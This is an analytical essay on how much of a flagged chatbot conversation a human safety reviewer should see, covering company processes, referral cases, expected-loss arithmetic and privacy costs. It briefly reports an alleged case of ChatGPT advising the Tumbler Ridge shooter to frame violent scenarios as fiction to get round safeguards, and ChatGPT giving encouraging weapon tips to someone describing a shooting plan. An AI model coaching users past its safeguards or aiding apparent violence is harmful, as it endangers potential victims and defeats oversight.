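# How Much of a Flagged AI Conversation a Human Reviewer Should See

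## How a flagged conversation reaches a human reader

Companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, use software to scan users' conversations for signs that someone may be in danger, that a user has broken the company's rules, or that the AI has behaved badly. When the software detects such a sign, it flags the conversation. Some flagged conversations go to a human reviewer, who reads the material and decides what to do. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, report a fault in the AI so that engineers can correct it, ban the account, or start the process of notifying a relative or the police.

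The system's designers must decide how much of the conversation the reviewer sees. A flag may rest on a single turn (one user message or one AI reply) out of hundreds. If reviewers see only that turn, they may act on a harmless conversation (a false alarm) or dismiss a dangerous or faulty one (a missed case). But if they see everything, they will read a lot that is irrelevant to the decision, and much of it will be personal. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) refers to the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT interactions.

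### Three kinds of human reading

OpenAI says on a help page about consumer data that authorised staff or outside contractors may open a user's content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix a fault, to handle a legal matter, and to improve its models. Investigation, support and model improvement are often conflated in public discussion.

Safety review begins with a flag, without the user asking for it, and the opt-out that OpenAI mentions applies only to model improvement. Raters, by contrast, read chats and judge the replies so that developers can train a better model, as Cox (2026) reported of OpenAI from leaked documents in *Inside 'Project Lily'*. A rater doesn't need to know whose chat it is, and Anthropic says in *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* that it detaches the chat from the user's ID before anyone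 reads it for this purpose. Safety review cannot permanently remove that link, because someone must be able to trace the chat to the account in order to ban it or send help. A user may also choose to have a chat read by asking for support or sending feedback with the chat attached.

Only safety review is at issue here, but a chat flagged for safety reasons may also be used for training. Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to use flagged conversations for model improvement even if the user has opted out, according to the copy kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

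### From the flag to the appeal

Suppose a ChatGPT user spends forty turns complaining about a former manager and then writes that the manager deserves to die. The main public account of what would happen next is OpenAI's statement *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026).

The first step is detection, for which OpenAI uses classifiers (models that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. These tools process the user's behaviour as well as their words, and can flag an account as well as a conversation. OpenAI says it looks beyond single messages because one that seems harmless alone can belong to a more worrying pattern, within a long conversation or across several. So the remark about the manager might raise a flag by itself, or forty turns of mounting anger might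 raise one before any threat appears.

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it routed the conversations of users who were planning to harm others into "specialized pipelines", where a small team with authority to ban accounts reviewed them. It is less clear whether every flagged conversation reaches a reviewer. According to the April statement, trained staff assess whatever the systems flag, but OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), last updated six days later, says its team "may review" flagged content. Older practice suggests that software handles some cases alone. In its report for 2024 under the EU's Digital Services Act, which obliges online services to account for their moderation, OpenAI described an automated system that tracked each account's violations and sent the user warnings. Violations that could end an account, it added, typically came from manual review.

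OpenAI says that at the first human reading, the reviewer assesses the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant patterns of behaviour over time. It explains that automated systems can pick up a signal without fully capturing intent or nuance. In the example, the reviewer would see the remark about the manager, at least some of the complaints before it, and perhaps some of the user's earlier activity. OpenAI does not say in the statement how much of each the reviewer sees, whether the reviewer can read other chats in full, or whether the user's name is visible. "Surrounding conversation" could mean the two turns before the remark or all forty.

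It does say that reviewers work in secure systems under confidentiality rules, with limited access to user information. The OpenAI help page is more specific. It says that only authorised people may open content, on a need-to-know basis and after privacy training, and that the company logs every access. It also says that OpenAI may send "select portions" of content to outside providers for safety purposes. This implies that some readers get less than the whole conversation, but the page doesn't explain how the portions are selected. These measures protect against a curious employee by restricting who may open a conversation and making it possible to check afterwards who did. How much of the conversation a reviewer sees is a separate matter, which "need to know" settles only once someone has worked out what the reviewer needs.

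The first reviewer can find a violation or a sign that the user may commit violence, send the case up for more detailed review, dismiss it, or give it low priority. Cases with indicators of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, which OpenAI reserves for a limited subset. Investigators there rate the overall risk against structured criteria, with what the company calls additional context and expertise. They presumably see more of the user's history than the first reviewer did, so OpenAI's process would already be staged, at least in outline.

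OpenAI's response depends on what the reviewer finds. It may ban all of the user's accounts, and it tries to stop the person from opening new ones. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI refers the case to the police, even if the user has not specified a target, a means and a time. If a teenager shows signs of acute distress, the company may alert a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's.

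A user who thinks the company made a mistake can appeal. OpenAI says it may notify the user of its reasons and may reassess the case using any information the user adds. For users in the United Kingdom, it aims to finish these reviews within ten business days, but allows longer for complex cases. The appeal is the first point in the process at which the user can explain what they wrote. Appeals can expose false alarms, but nobody appeals a dismissal, so missed cases come to light only if something happens later. OpenAI describes notices to users it acts against, but neither document mentions one for a user whose chat a reviewer read and then dismissed.

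### What other companies publish, and how long they keep flagged chats

Anthropic's rules on who may read conversations are close to OpenAI's. By default, its employees cannot open a user's conversations. According to Anthropic, the exceptions are chats the user has agreed to share as part of feedback and chats the company needs to review to enforce its usage policy, and only designated members of its trust and safety team can access the latter, again on a need-to-know basis. There is little public information about how much of a chat they see. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes several classifiers that run alongside the conversation, each a version of Claude set to watch for one type of harm, and says the company takes action against accounts that break the rules. The report does not disclose how much of a flagged chat a person reads before the company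 takes action.

Microsoft's documentation covers a different setting, the Azure OpenAI service, which businesses use to build their own products on OpenAI's models. In March 2025, it described a second check, either automated or human, on prompts and replies that classifiers had marked as harmful or that seemed part of an abusive pattern. Volume and repetition counted towards the severity score, so a customer whose traffic included repeated attempts to break the model's safeguards would rank above one with a single bad prompt. The system is meant to spot abusive customers, and its rules do not carry over to a consumer chatbot where a person talks about their own life.

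A reviewer can only look back over what the company has kept, and any stored chat can be read again. When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI removes it within 30 days, unless it has already stripped the chat of identifying details or has to keep it for security or legal reasons. It may keep a copy of a "temporary" chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), the company may keep content or account data for longer after a ban. The policy sets no maximum and lists only factors that OpenAI weighs, such as the sensitivity of the information and the risk from unauthorised disclosure.

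Anthropic says it keeps the text of a flagged chat for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. As the company words it, the automated flag triggers this rule, so a chat that a reviewer would quickly clear appears to fall under the same two-year limit as a real violation. The scores can remain for five years after the text is deleted, and anyone who consults them in that period is relying on an automated judgment of a conversation that nobody can reread.

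### How many conversations reviewers read

The firmest number is for the last stage, referral to law enforcement. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, according to a figure it published on 30 October. Both Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, and Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reported it. Rijo notes that the company gave no data for earlier quarters, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no count of the users or conversations behind the referrals. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not listed the measures it will include. The most useful measure for deciding what reviewers should see would be the number of conversations that a person opened and dismissed.

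According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for child abuse material, from January to June 2026. That is roughly 300 times the rate of the police referrals, but the two figures describe different work. In 2024 OpenAI was matching uploaded images and video against databases of known abuse material, and a human moderator checked what the classifiers picked out. Reviewers seldom need the earlier conversation to tell whether an image is illegal, but they may need it to judge a threat or a sign of distress.

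In early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. By that August the company had its pipeline for threats to others, but it was not referring self-harm cases to the police at that time. Each expansion of the review has brought in conversations that are more intimate and harder to interpret than an attempted fraud.

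Journalists have reported that too few people do this work. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to trawl through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. One member, whom the story calls Sarah, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. In 2025, OpenAI itself described the group as "a small team". Neither phrase gives a headcount, but a backlog affects how much of a conversation reviewers should see, because reviewers who are behind have little time for long ones. A rule that entitles them to the full text may in practice mean that they skim it.

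Most of what the reviewers read will be harmless, even if the software is good, because the base rate (the share of all conversations in which the danger is real) is low. Suppose that 100 out of a million conversations involve a real plan to hurt someone, and that a good detector flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The reviewers then receive 90 dangerous conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred is dangerous. Cutting the error rate tenfold, to 0.1 per cent, still leaves about eleven harmless conversations for every dangerous one. The company could demand stronger evidence before raising a flag, but it would then miss more of the 100, and companies often prefer to flag too much. In *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?*, a page about the filter on one of its developer tools, OpenAI accepts that some safe text will trip the filter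 because this lowers the risk of missing real harm. A larger proportion of flagged conversations is harmful for common offences such as spam, where the base rate is higher. For planned violence the proportion is bound to be low, so most people whose conversations a reviewer opens on that ground have done nothing wrong.

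## Decide what the reviewer has to judge

How much text a reviewer needs depends on the decision they have to make. In early April 2026, a journalist asked ChatGPT how to keep an AR-15 rifle from jamming and mentioned a plan to practise "shooting a lot of things in a short amount of time". ChatGPT replied with detailed tips and some encouragement (Mother Jones, 2026). If the software had flagged this exchange, a reviewer could decide whether ChatGPT should have answered that way from the question and answer, regardless of who asked. But if the reviewer had to decide whether the user was about to shoot someone, they would want to know that the user was a journalist testing the chatbot, which isn't in either message.

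### Five decisions and the facts each one needs

A reviewer can make five decisions about a flagged conversation, sometimes more than one at once.

| Decision | Facts the reviewer needs | Does the reviewer need to know who the user is? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the AI's behaviour | What the user asked, what the AI replied, and any earlier turn that should have changed the reply | Rarely |
| Dismiss the flag | Enough to rule out the other four | Rarely, unless the flag concerns a possible threat |
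| Ban the account | Which rule the user broke, whether the words were a real request, and whether the user has done it before | Only which account it is |
| Alert a relative | Signs of acute distress, how urgent they are, and whether the relative is safe to tell | Age and the linked contact |
| Refer to the police | Intent, target, means, timing, past behaviour and location | Yes |

A reviewer who is judging the AI usually doesn't need the user's name or account history. The user's age sometimes matters, since a reply that suits an adult may be wrong for a child, but the reviewer only needs to know whether the user is under 18.

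Dismissing a flag is often easy when, for example, one line shows that the flagged sentence is a song lyric. But a reviewer who dismisses a possible threat has also decided against a referral, and needs the same facts as a reviewer who makes a referral.

Before banning a user, the reviewer has to tell the user's own plans from a quotation or a scene in a novel, which may require reading some of the earlier turns. Deciding whether to alert a relative can require reading more, because a distressed teenager may be writing about a violent father, and a message to that father could make things worse. The reviewer has to read such passages even though the parent never will, since OpenAI says it gives parents only the information they need to support the teenager's safety.

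Deciding on a referral requires the most context, some of which is outside the flagged conversation. Mother Jones describes chat logs that a Tallahassee television station obtained after the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Three minutes before the first shots, the alleged gunman asked ChatGPT how to take the safety off a shotgun. Any new gun owner might ask that, but in earlier conversations he had written of suicidal thoughts, asked what happens in court to school shooters, and asked when the student union would be busiest. Three minutes is too short for a human review, so a reviewer could have helped only by reading those earlier conversations when they took place.

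Other facts a reviewer needs are not in any conversation. When OpenAI disclosed its referral policy in August 2025, Futurism asked how the company would find a user's precise location for emergency responders. It also asked how OpenAI would guard against "swatters", people who impersonate someone else and make threats so that armed police go to the victim's home. Reading more turns won't tell a reviewer where the user is or whether they are an impersonator. For that, the reviewer needs account data, such as where the user logged in and whether the account belongs to the person it names. The decision about how much to show therefore covers account records as well as conversation text.

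### Tumbler Ridge: too little text or too high a threshold?

In June 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to tell the police about a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the case, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that human reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether the account warranted a referral. OpenAI banned the account and made no referral. On 10 February 2026 the user killed two members of her family at home, then five children and an educator at a secondary school, and then herself.

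The best evidence that the reviewers applied too high a threshold, rather than saw too little, comes from O'Leary's letter. In 2025 OpenAI required "credible and imminent planning" before it would make a referral. It later adopted its current, looser criteria, which don't depend on a stated target, means and time, and brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the same account under the new protocol if it discovered it today. The chats are the same, so the different outcome must come from the rule and the people applying it.

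OpenAI wrote this sixteen days after the attack, when it knew what the user had gone on to do and was under pressure from ministers. A fairer test would apply the new rule to old cases whose outcomes the reviewers don't know. The number of decisions that changed would show how much depended on the threshold. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed to reassess previously flagged cases, but *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the company did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit.

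Some evidence supports the other explanation. O'Leary says the 2025 decision rested on "what we could see at that time", which could mean that the reviewers had a limited view or that the user had not given a clear sign of her plans. In September 2026 a magazine alleged that ChatGPT had advised the shooter to get round its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the magazine did not describe its sources. If those exchanges were among the ones OpenAI reviewed, the amount of text could have mattered a great deal, because a reviewer who saw only the violent scenes would not have known that the fiction was a way round the safeguards. But a dozen people debated several days of chats, which suggests that they saw more than a fragment.

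The victims' lawyers offer a third explanation. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the company's global affairs team overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer denies that public relations or politics play any part in such decisions. If the plaintiffs are right, the reviewers saw enough of the chat and judged it correctly, so showing it to them differently would not have changed the outcome.

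The Government of British Columbia (2026) calls the messages "explicit, flagged threats", which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account. The chats may settle the matter. OpenAI has gone to court to resist a demand by the province's privacy commissioner for documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026), but it has failed to keep the logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*). On the evidence so far, the fault more likely lies with the threshold or with the people who have the final say over it.

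Reviewers might have read every word and still missed the most important facts. Mother Jones reports that the shooter had a history of suicidal thoughts and involuntary hospitalisation. Police had come to her home in 2023 after she started a fire, and at one point they took guns from the house and later returned them. (She used other guns in the attack.) OpenAI would have known this only if she had mentioned it, but the police already knew some of it. In a case like this, a referral to the police can be more informative than reading more of the conversation, because it combines what the company knows with what the police know.

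It is uncertain whether a referral would have worked. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports that British Columbia is suing the company and says "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". Mother Jones is more doubtful, because the police and health services had already had warnings. The reviewers clearly had enough text to decide on a ban, but the ban achieved little. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the authorities had released her name.

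### A diary entry and a joke

In two later cases Anthropic did go to the police, and the users had innocent explanations. Early on 26 September 2026, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring picked up both messages and passed them to human reviewers because of their severity, and the reviewers alerted the police. Deputies arrested her at home, and prosecutors charged her with a felony. *You are never truly anonymous* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the sheriff as saying that she later said she uses AI like a "diary".

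The first message identified a target, and she mentioned a gun about twenty hours later in the second. Someone who judged only the threat on Saturday morning would not have known about the gun. Neither message shows whether she meant the threat. Her earlier entries might have helped show this if they contained months of violent venting that came to nothing, or a grievance that had been getting worse. Anthropic has not said whether the reviewer looked at any of them.

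TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* reports that the Florida law applies only if the writer makes the threat in a way that lets another person view it, which is an odd requirement to apply to a diary. It is for the court to decide whether a chat with an AI qualifies. The reviewer had to decide whether people were in danger, and could do that without deciding whether the woman had committed a crime.

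In the San Francisco case, a man told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought an AR-15 and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned him and told the police the following Tuesday at 9 a.m. The man told the San Francisco Standard, a local news site, that he had been joking, and by 4 September the police had not arrested or charged him. An Anthropic spokesperson told the site that the company's safeguards process was "working as intended". Brinsa (2026) gives this account in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* and points out that Anthropic has published no threshold for either referral.

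A reviewer can check the turns before the threat for signs of a joke, such as the tone and what the man had been asking Claude to do. But nothing he wrote can prove that he owned a rifle. The dates are also hard to interpret. More than three days was a long time to wait if Anthropic thought an attack was imminent, and if it did not, it had time to read more before calling the police. Because the threat was against its own staff, the company had reason to be cautious, but it was also a poor judge of whether its caution was justified.

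The police had less information than the reviewer. According to Boguslaw in the Prospect, relaying the Standard's reporting, Anthropic cited its own policy in declining to show them the messages. Officers therefore had to judge whether the man was joking without being able to read what he had written.

### When it is worth reading more

These decisions involve the same trade-off, and some arithmetic makes it easier to see. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, given what the reviewer has read so far. A reviewer who dismisses the flag now faces an expected loss of p times the cost of a missed case. A reviewer who acts now faces an expected loss of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. The better choice is whichever is smaller, so the expected loss from deciding now is:

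**L = min(p × cost of a missed case, (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm)**

The reviewer should read more only if the expected reduction in L outweighs the harm of exposing more of the conversation. Even perfect information can't reduce L below zero, so the benefit of reading more can't exceed the current value of L.

Suppose a missed case carries a loss of 100 units and a false alarm a loss of 5. If p is 0.1, the expected loss is 10 for dismissing and 4.5 for acting, so L is 4.5. If p is 0.001, the expected loss is 0.1 for dismissing and about 5 for acting, so L is 0.1. Further reading could be worth 45 times as much in the first conversation as in the second. L peaks at about 4.8, when p is about 4.8 per cent and the two choices have the same expected loss. The reviewer should act if p is above that threshold and dismiss if it is below. Reading is most valuable when p is close to the threshold.

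Real readers make mistakes, so reading is worth less than L. Suppose a reader of the full conversation recognises 90 per cent of dangerous cases and wrongly acts on 2 per cent of harmless ones. At p = 0.1, the expected loss after reading is 1 from missed cases plus 0.09 from false alarms. Reading reduces the expected loss from 4.5 to 1.09, so the reviewer should read on if the loss from exposing the conversation is less than 3.41. At p = 0.001, reading is worth nothing because it could not change the decision. Even if the full text looked dangerous, the probability of danger would rise only to about 4.3 per cent, still below the threshold for acting. The reviewer would dismiss the flag anyway, and the user would have lost some privacy.

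The harm from a mistake depends on the decision. A wrongful ban is a nuisance that an appeal can reverse, but a wrongful police referral may bring armed officers to someone's door. Mother Jones reports that after Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI gave the distress of needless police contact as one reason for caution. If the loss from a false alarm is 50, L at p = 0.1 rises from 4.5 to 10, and the best choice without further reading changes from acting to dismissing. A reviewer can therefore be justified in reading more of a conversation before a referral than before a ban, even when the probability of danger is the same.

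The estimated harm from a missed case should include only the harm that the action would have prevented. If a banned user can open another account the same day, failing to ban them does less harm than the attack they may be planning.

Under this rule, who benefits from further reading depends on p. When p is low, the reviewer will dismiss the flag unless something worse turns up, so reading on protects possible victims. When p is high, as it may be when a user threatens an attack and then mentions a new gun, the reviewer will act unless something clears the user, so reading on protects the user. In the Florida case, further reading could have changed the outcome only in the woman's favour.

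Reviewers can't know p precisely, and the costs here are invented. But a company could still sort cases into rough bands, as OpenAI's structured risk ratings might allow, and set a limit for each band on how much its reviewers may open.

### An invented queue of 10,000 flags

To apply the rule to a whole queue, suppose the software raises 10,000 flags, of which 100 are real and 9,900 are harmless. The company could give reviewers only an excerpt (the flagged turn and a fixed number of turns around it), or it could give them every conversation in full. It could also use staged access, in which reviewers read the excerpt first and open the rest only if they find a reason to in the excerpt. The error rates are assumptions chosen to show how the calculation works.

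| | Excerpt only | Everything in full | Staged access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of real cases caught | 80% | 90% | 95% at the first stage, then 90% of those |
| Share of harmless cases acted on | 5% | 2% | About 14% pass the first stage, then 10% of those |
| Conversations read in full | 0 | 10,000 | 1,495 |
| Real cases caught | 80 | 90 | About 86 |
| False alarms | 495 | 198 | 140 |
| Total loss, at costs of 100 and 5 | 4,475 | 1,990 | About 2,150 |

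With staged access, the first reader sends anything doubtful to a second reader, a total of 95 real cases and 1,400 harmless ones. The second reader sees those 1,495 conversations in full, confirms 90 per cent of the real cases and wrongly acts on 10 per cent of the harmless ones.

Reading everything gives the lowest total loss before counting privacy, but it beats staged access by only 160 units. It catches four or five more real cases, produces 58 more false alarms and exposes another 8,505 full conversations, so the net gain is about 0.02 units for each extra conversation. To prefer it, the company would have to consider one false alarm worse than having strangers read more than 260 people's full chats.

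The first stage does well because it sorts the queue by p. About 6.4 per cent of the conversations it passes on are real, and their L is about 4.7. Of those it drops, five in 8,505 are real, and their L is about 0.06. Even a perfect reader could gain no more than 0.06 per conversation by opening the dropped ones.

A company that fears a mass shooting might consider a missed case far worse than twenty false alarms. If a missed case counts as 1,000 units of harm, reading everything in full prevents about 0.5 units for each extra conversation, a tenth of the harm of a false alarm. Some people would accept that trade-off. The case for staged access is therefore weaker for threats to life than for ordinary rule-breaking, unless the first stage misses very little.

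The figure of 86 also assumes that the second reader is no more or less likely to recognise a real case because the first reader passed it on. If a full reading would have missed the five real cases that the first stage drops, staged access catches 90. The second stage misjudges more than 2 per cent of harmless cases, the rate for reading everything, because the 1,400 it receives are those that looked worst in the excerpt. If a second reader could clear them as easily as any others, there would be 28 false alarms. If every harmless conversation that a full reader would misjudge also looks bad in the excerpt, there would be 198, and staged access would lose its advantage on false alarms. A company would have to use its own flags to measure how much the two stages' errors overlap.

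### If privacy is a right

Some people will object to weighing exposure against caught cases at all. They see privacy as a right that a company may not override just because the total benefit exceeds the total harm. The 9,900 harmless users gain nothing from the cases that reviewers catch, and adding their small losses together doesn't compensate any of them. It also matters who decides how much weight exposure gets. The company loses little when a stranger reads a user's chat but can lose a lot from a missed case, so it has a strong reason to give exposure almost no weight. Bond reports that people present at the Tumbler Ridge shooting filed thirty complaints against OpenAI in a single day.

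One reply is to treat the right as a fixed cap, which philosophers call a side constraint. The company first decides what reviewers may never do, however useful it would be, and then applies the rule within that limit. The cap could cover the whole queue, say 1,000 full readings for every 10,000 flags, and reviewers would open the conversations where they expect L to fall most. This limits the total but doesn't guarantee protection for any particular user. A cap for each person protects them better. For example, the company could bar reviewers from opening a full conversation unless what they have already read puts the chance of danger above 2 per cent. In the invented queue, the average flag starts at 1 per cent, so no conversation would qualify at the outset. After reviewers read the excerpts, the 1,495 conversations with worrying excerpts would qualify, with an average chance of danger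 of 6.4 per cent.

Someone still has to choose the cap, and if they do so by weighing missed cases against privacy, they are making the same trade-off at an earlier stage. A strict defender of the right may also reject the excerpt, or the automatic scan that comes before it. But a cap that the company set and published in advance still applies when a frightening message arrives, whereas a reviewer who applies only the rule, case by case, can always argue that the threat is frightening enough to justify opening one more chat.

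## Count what being read costs the user

Deciding how much of a conversation to show a reviewer means giving some weight to the harms of exposing it. Those harms are easy to overlook because most people whose chats a reviewer opens never find out.

### What users put in their chats

In DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, 32 per cent of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they kept from close friends, parents or medical professionals. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy, so it benefits from such findings. Interviews in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) suggest how this happens. One participant had talked to a chatbot at length about grieving for their father, and felt understood because it recalled their earlier conversations. A few others stuck to typing because they thought they would reveal more than they meant to if they spoke.

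Suppose a reviewer opened the grieving participant's chats because of one bleak sentence, then dismissed the flag. The participant would be embarrassed only if they found out. But even if they never did, they would have lost control over who knew about their grief.

Accepting a company's terms is weak evidence that a user expected a person to read their conversations. Every provider that Christakis (2026) examined in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* reserves the right to have people do this, but only Google's Gemini warns users in the chat interface not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Users of the other chatbots have to learn about human review from the company's policies. A Stanford team comparing six US companies' privacy rules had to work through 28 lengthy documents, according to Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025).

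The most useful evidence on what users find acceptable is *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users. In it, 82 per cent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, although only 22 per cent chose "highly sensitive". Participants considered chats more sensitive than emails but less so than text messages and phone calls.

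Each participant also read 30 short scenarios in which someone received their ChatGPT conversations, and rated how appropriate and how worrying each one was. The researchers randomly varied seven details: the recipient, the recipient's location, the purpose, which conversations the recipient got, whether the user had agreed to this or knew about it, whether the chats were anonymous, and whether they still contained identifying details. Appropriateness averaged 37.6 out of 100. It fell by about 4 points if the user didn't know about the data collection, by 2 if identifying details remained, and by 1.4 if the chats weren't anonymous. The other four details made no measurable difference. Participants rated an insurance company much like a hospital as a recipient, and fighting terrorism much like improving the product as a purpose.

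Telling users about the collection worked about as well as asking them in advance. This helps safety reviewers, who can't ask permission before reading a possible threat but can tell users that they read such messages. However, the effects are small. Even with consent, anonymity and no identifying details, the baseline scenario scored only about 41, so the safeguards made the use only slightly less unwelcome. No scenario involved a reviewer reading one flagged chat to prevent a death, which people might judge quite differently.

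*Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, by Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg, found a similar pattern when 157 people rated proposed research projects. Anonymisation and explicit consent made people more willing to take part, and longer storage and broader access to data made them less willing. They were no less willing when a company rather than a federal body managed the AI.

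How much private material a reviewer sees also depends on which part of the chat they open. Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Confessions*, used software to search 100,342 conversations with ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini for private disclosures, and found them in 8 per cent. In 407 longer conversations they examined, 709 of the 1,182 disclosures (60 per cent) came in the last quarter of the user's turns, so a turn in that quarter contained, on average, about 4.5 times as many disclosures as an earlier one. A short excerpt from near the end of a long chat may therefore still contain much of what the user would least like a stranger to read.

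The sample consisted of conversations that users had shared through public links and search engines had indexed. People presumably share chats they think are harmless, or ones that ended in a particular way, so the 60 per cent figure may not hold for private chats. The software also missed 31 of the 100 conversations in which human experts found a private disclosure. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that users may open up as they grow comfortable, or may simply give background first and specifics later.

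### The people the user writes about

Chats also expose people who have never used the chatbot. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) studied a collection of a million conversations that users had agreed to share. Some users had pasted in private emails and text messages word for word, often about work or money. A professor drafting a recommendation letter gave details of a student's courses and his mark of 76, and there is no sign that the student had agreed to this.

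The study's detector found identifying information in more than 70 per cent of sampled queries. That figure overstates the exposure of real people, because the detector also counted organisations, and many of the names came from stories and role-play. But the detector missed material with no name attached, such as sexual preferences and drug use.

The people a user mentions in a flagged chat are often central to what the reviewer has to judge. The complaints about a former manager show whether the user's anger is growing, but they may also include accusations about the manager's marriage or drinking. The manager can't correct them or appeal, and has no way of knowing that a stranger has read them. But the manager is also the possible victim, and would probably want someone to read the threat. It is harder to justify exposing a sister or ex-partner who is mentioned in the same conversation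 but is in no danger.

### Misuse by staff, and leaks

Some people with access to private material abuse it. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, of letting every employee and hundreds of contractors watch customers' private videos. The agency said one employee viewed thousands of recordings from the cameras of at least 81 women over several months in 2017, and stopped only when a colleague found out. Ring could not tell how many others had done the same because it had not monitored access. It agreed to pay $5.8 million.

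Chatbot reviewers work under tighter rules, at least on paper. OpenAI says it logs every access, which Ring had failed to do. But a log of who opened a chat is less useful when opening chats is the person's job. If a reviewer gets a real flag on an acquaintance's chat and reads the person's history out of curiosity, the log looks the same as if they were being conscientious. Limiting how much a reviewer can see for each flag makes this easier to spot, because a curious reviewer has to ask for more.

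Private writing can leak by accident. Many American schools use Gaggle, software that scans what pupils write on school accounts and devices for signs of self-harm, bullying or violence. When reporters from the Seattle Times and the Associated Press asked Vancouver Public Schools in Washington state for records about its monitoring, the district accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, as Fortune (2025) reported. According to Newsday, the files had no password or firewall, so anyone with the link could read them. The writing that triggered alerts in the district included an online diary in which a gay teenager described struggling with homophobic parents.

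Tran and colleagues mention that WotNot, a chatbot provider, left more than 340,000 private chat logs exposed in an unprotected cloud system in 2024. That leak had nothing to do with safety review, but leaking a review file would be worse than leaking a random chat log. A review file gathers the most alarming passages in one place and, if it is for a ban or a referral, also links them to an account or a name.

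### Help that nobody asked for

The Lawrence Journal-World reported that when the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, introduced Gaggle in November 2023, administrators received nearly 190 alerts in under a month, many outside school hours. The superintendent admitted that staff were unprepared. The Associated Press later obtained ten months of the district's data and reported in 2025 that officials had judged almost two-thirds of more than 1,200 alerts to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework.

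About a third of the alerts deserved attention. That is a much better rate than a chatbot company can expect for planned violence, but it doesn't measure how serious each mistake is. Little is lost if a head teacher reads a harmless essay, but a school that rings the parents of the teenager with the diary may do serious harm, even though the software was right that the teenager was unhappy. An adult may be arrested, as happened to the Florida woman who used Claude as a diary.

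Reviewers who see more text should make fewer of these mistakes, so more reading can reduce unwanted intervention. But it makes the other harms here (embarrassment, the exposure of third parties, staff misuse and leaks) more likely or more serious.

### Saying less to a reader

If people expect someone to read their chats, they may say less. This would affect every user, including those whom the software never flags.

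The best-known experiments used a virtual interviewer, an animated figure on a screen that asked people about their mental health. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues told some participants that the figure was fully automated and others that a person in another room was watching, listening and controlling it. In both groups, a person controlled the figure for some participants and software controlled it for others. Participants who thought a person was there reported more fear of being judged (18.6 against 16.5 on the researchers' scale) and tried harder to make a good impression. Who was actually in control made no difference to either measure. One participant complained about the listeners: "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

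The experiment measured how people felt about disclosing, not what they disclosed. The researchers also dropped more than a third of the 239 people they recruited, including everyone who hadn't believed what they were told, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. But in a companion paper by Lucas and colleagues, also from 2014, observers rated participants who believed they were alone with a computer as more willing to disclose. These participants also showed their emotions more strongly, and USC Today, the researchers' university news site, described them as more honest about their symptoms.

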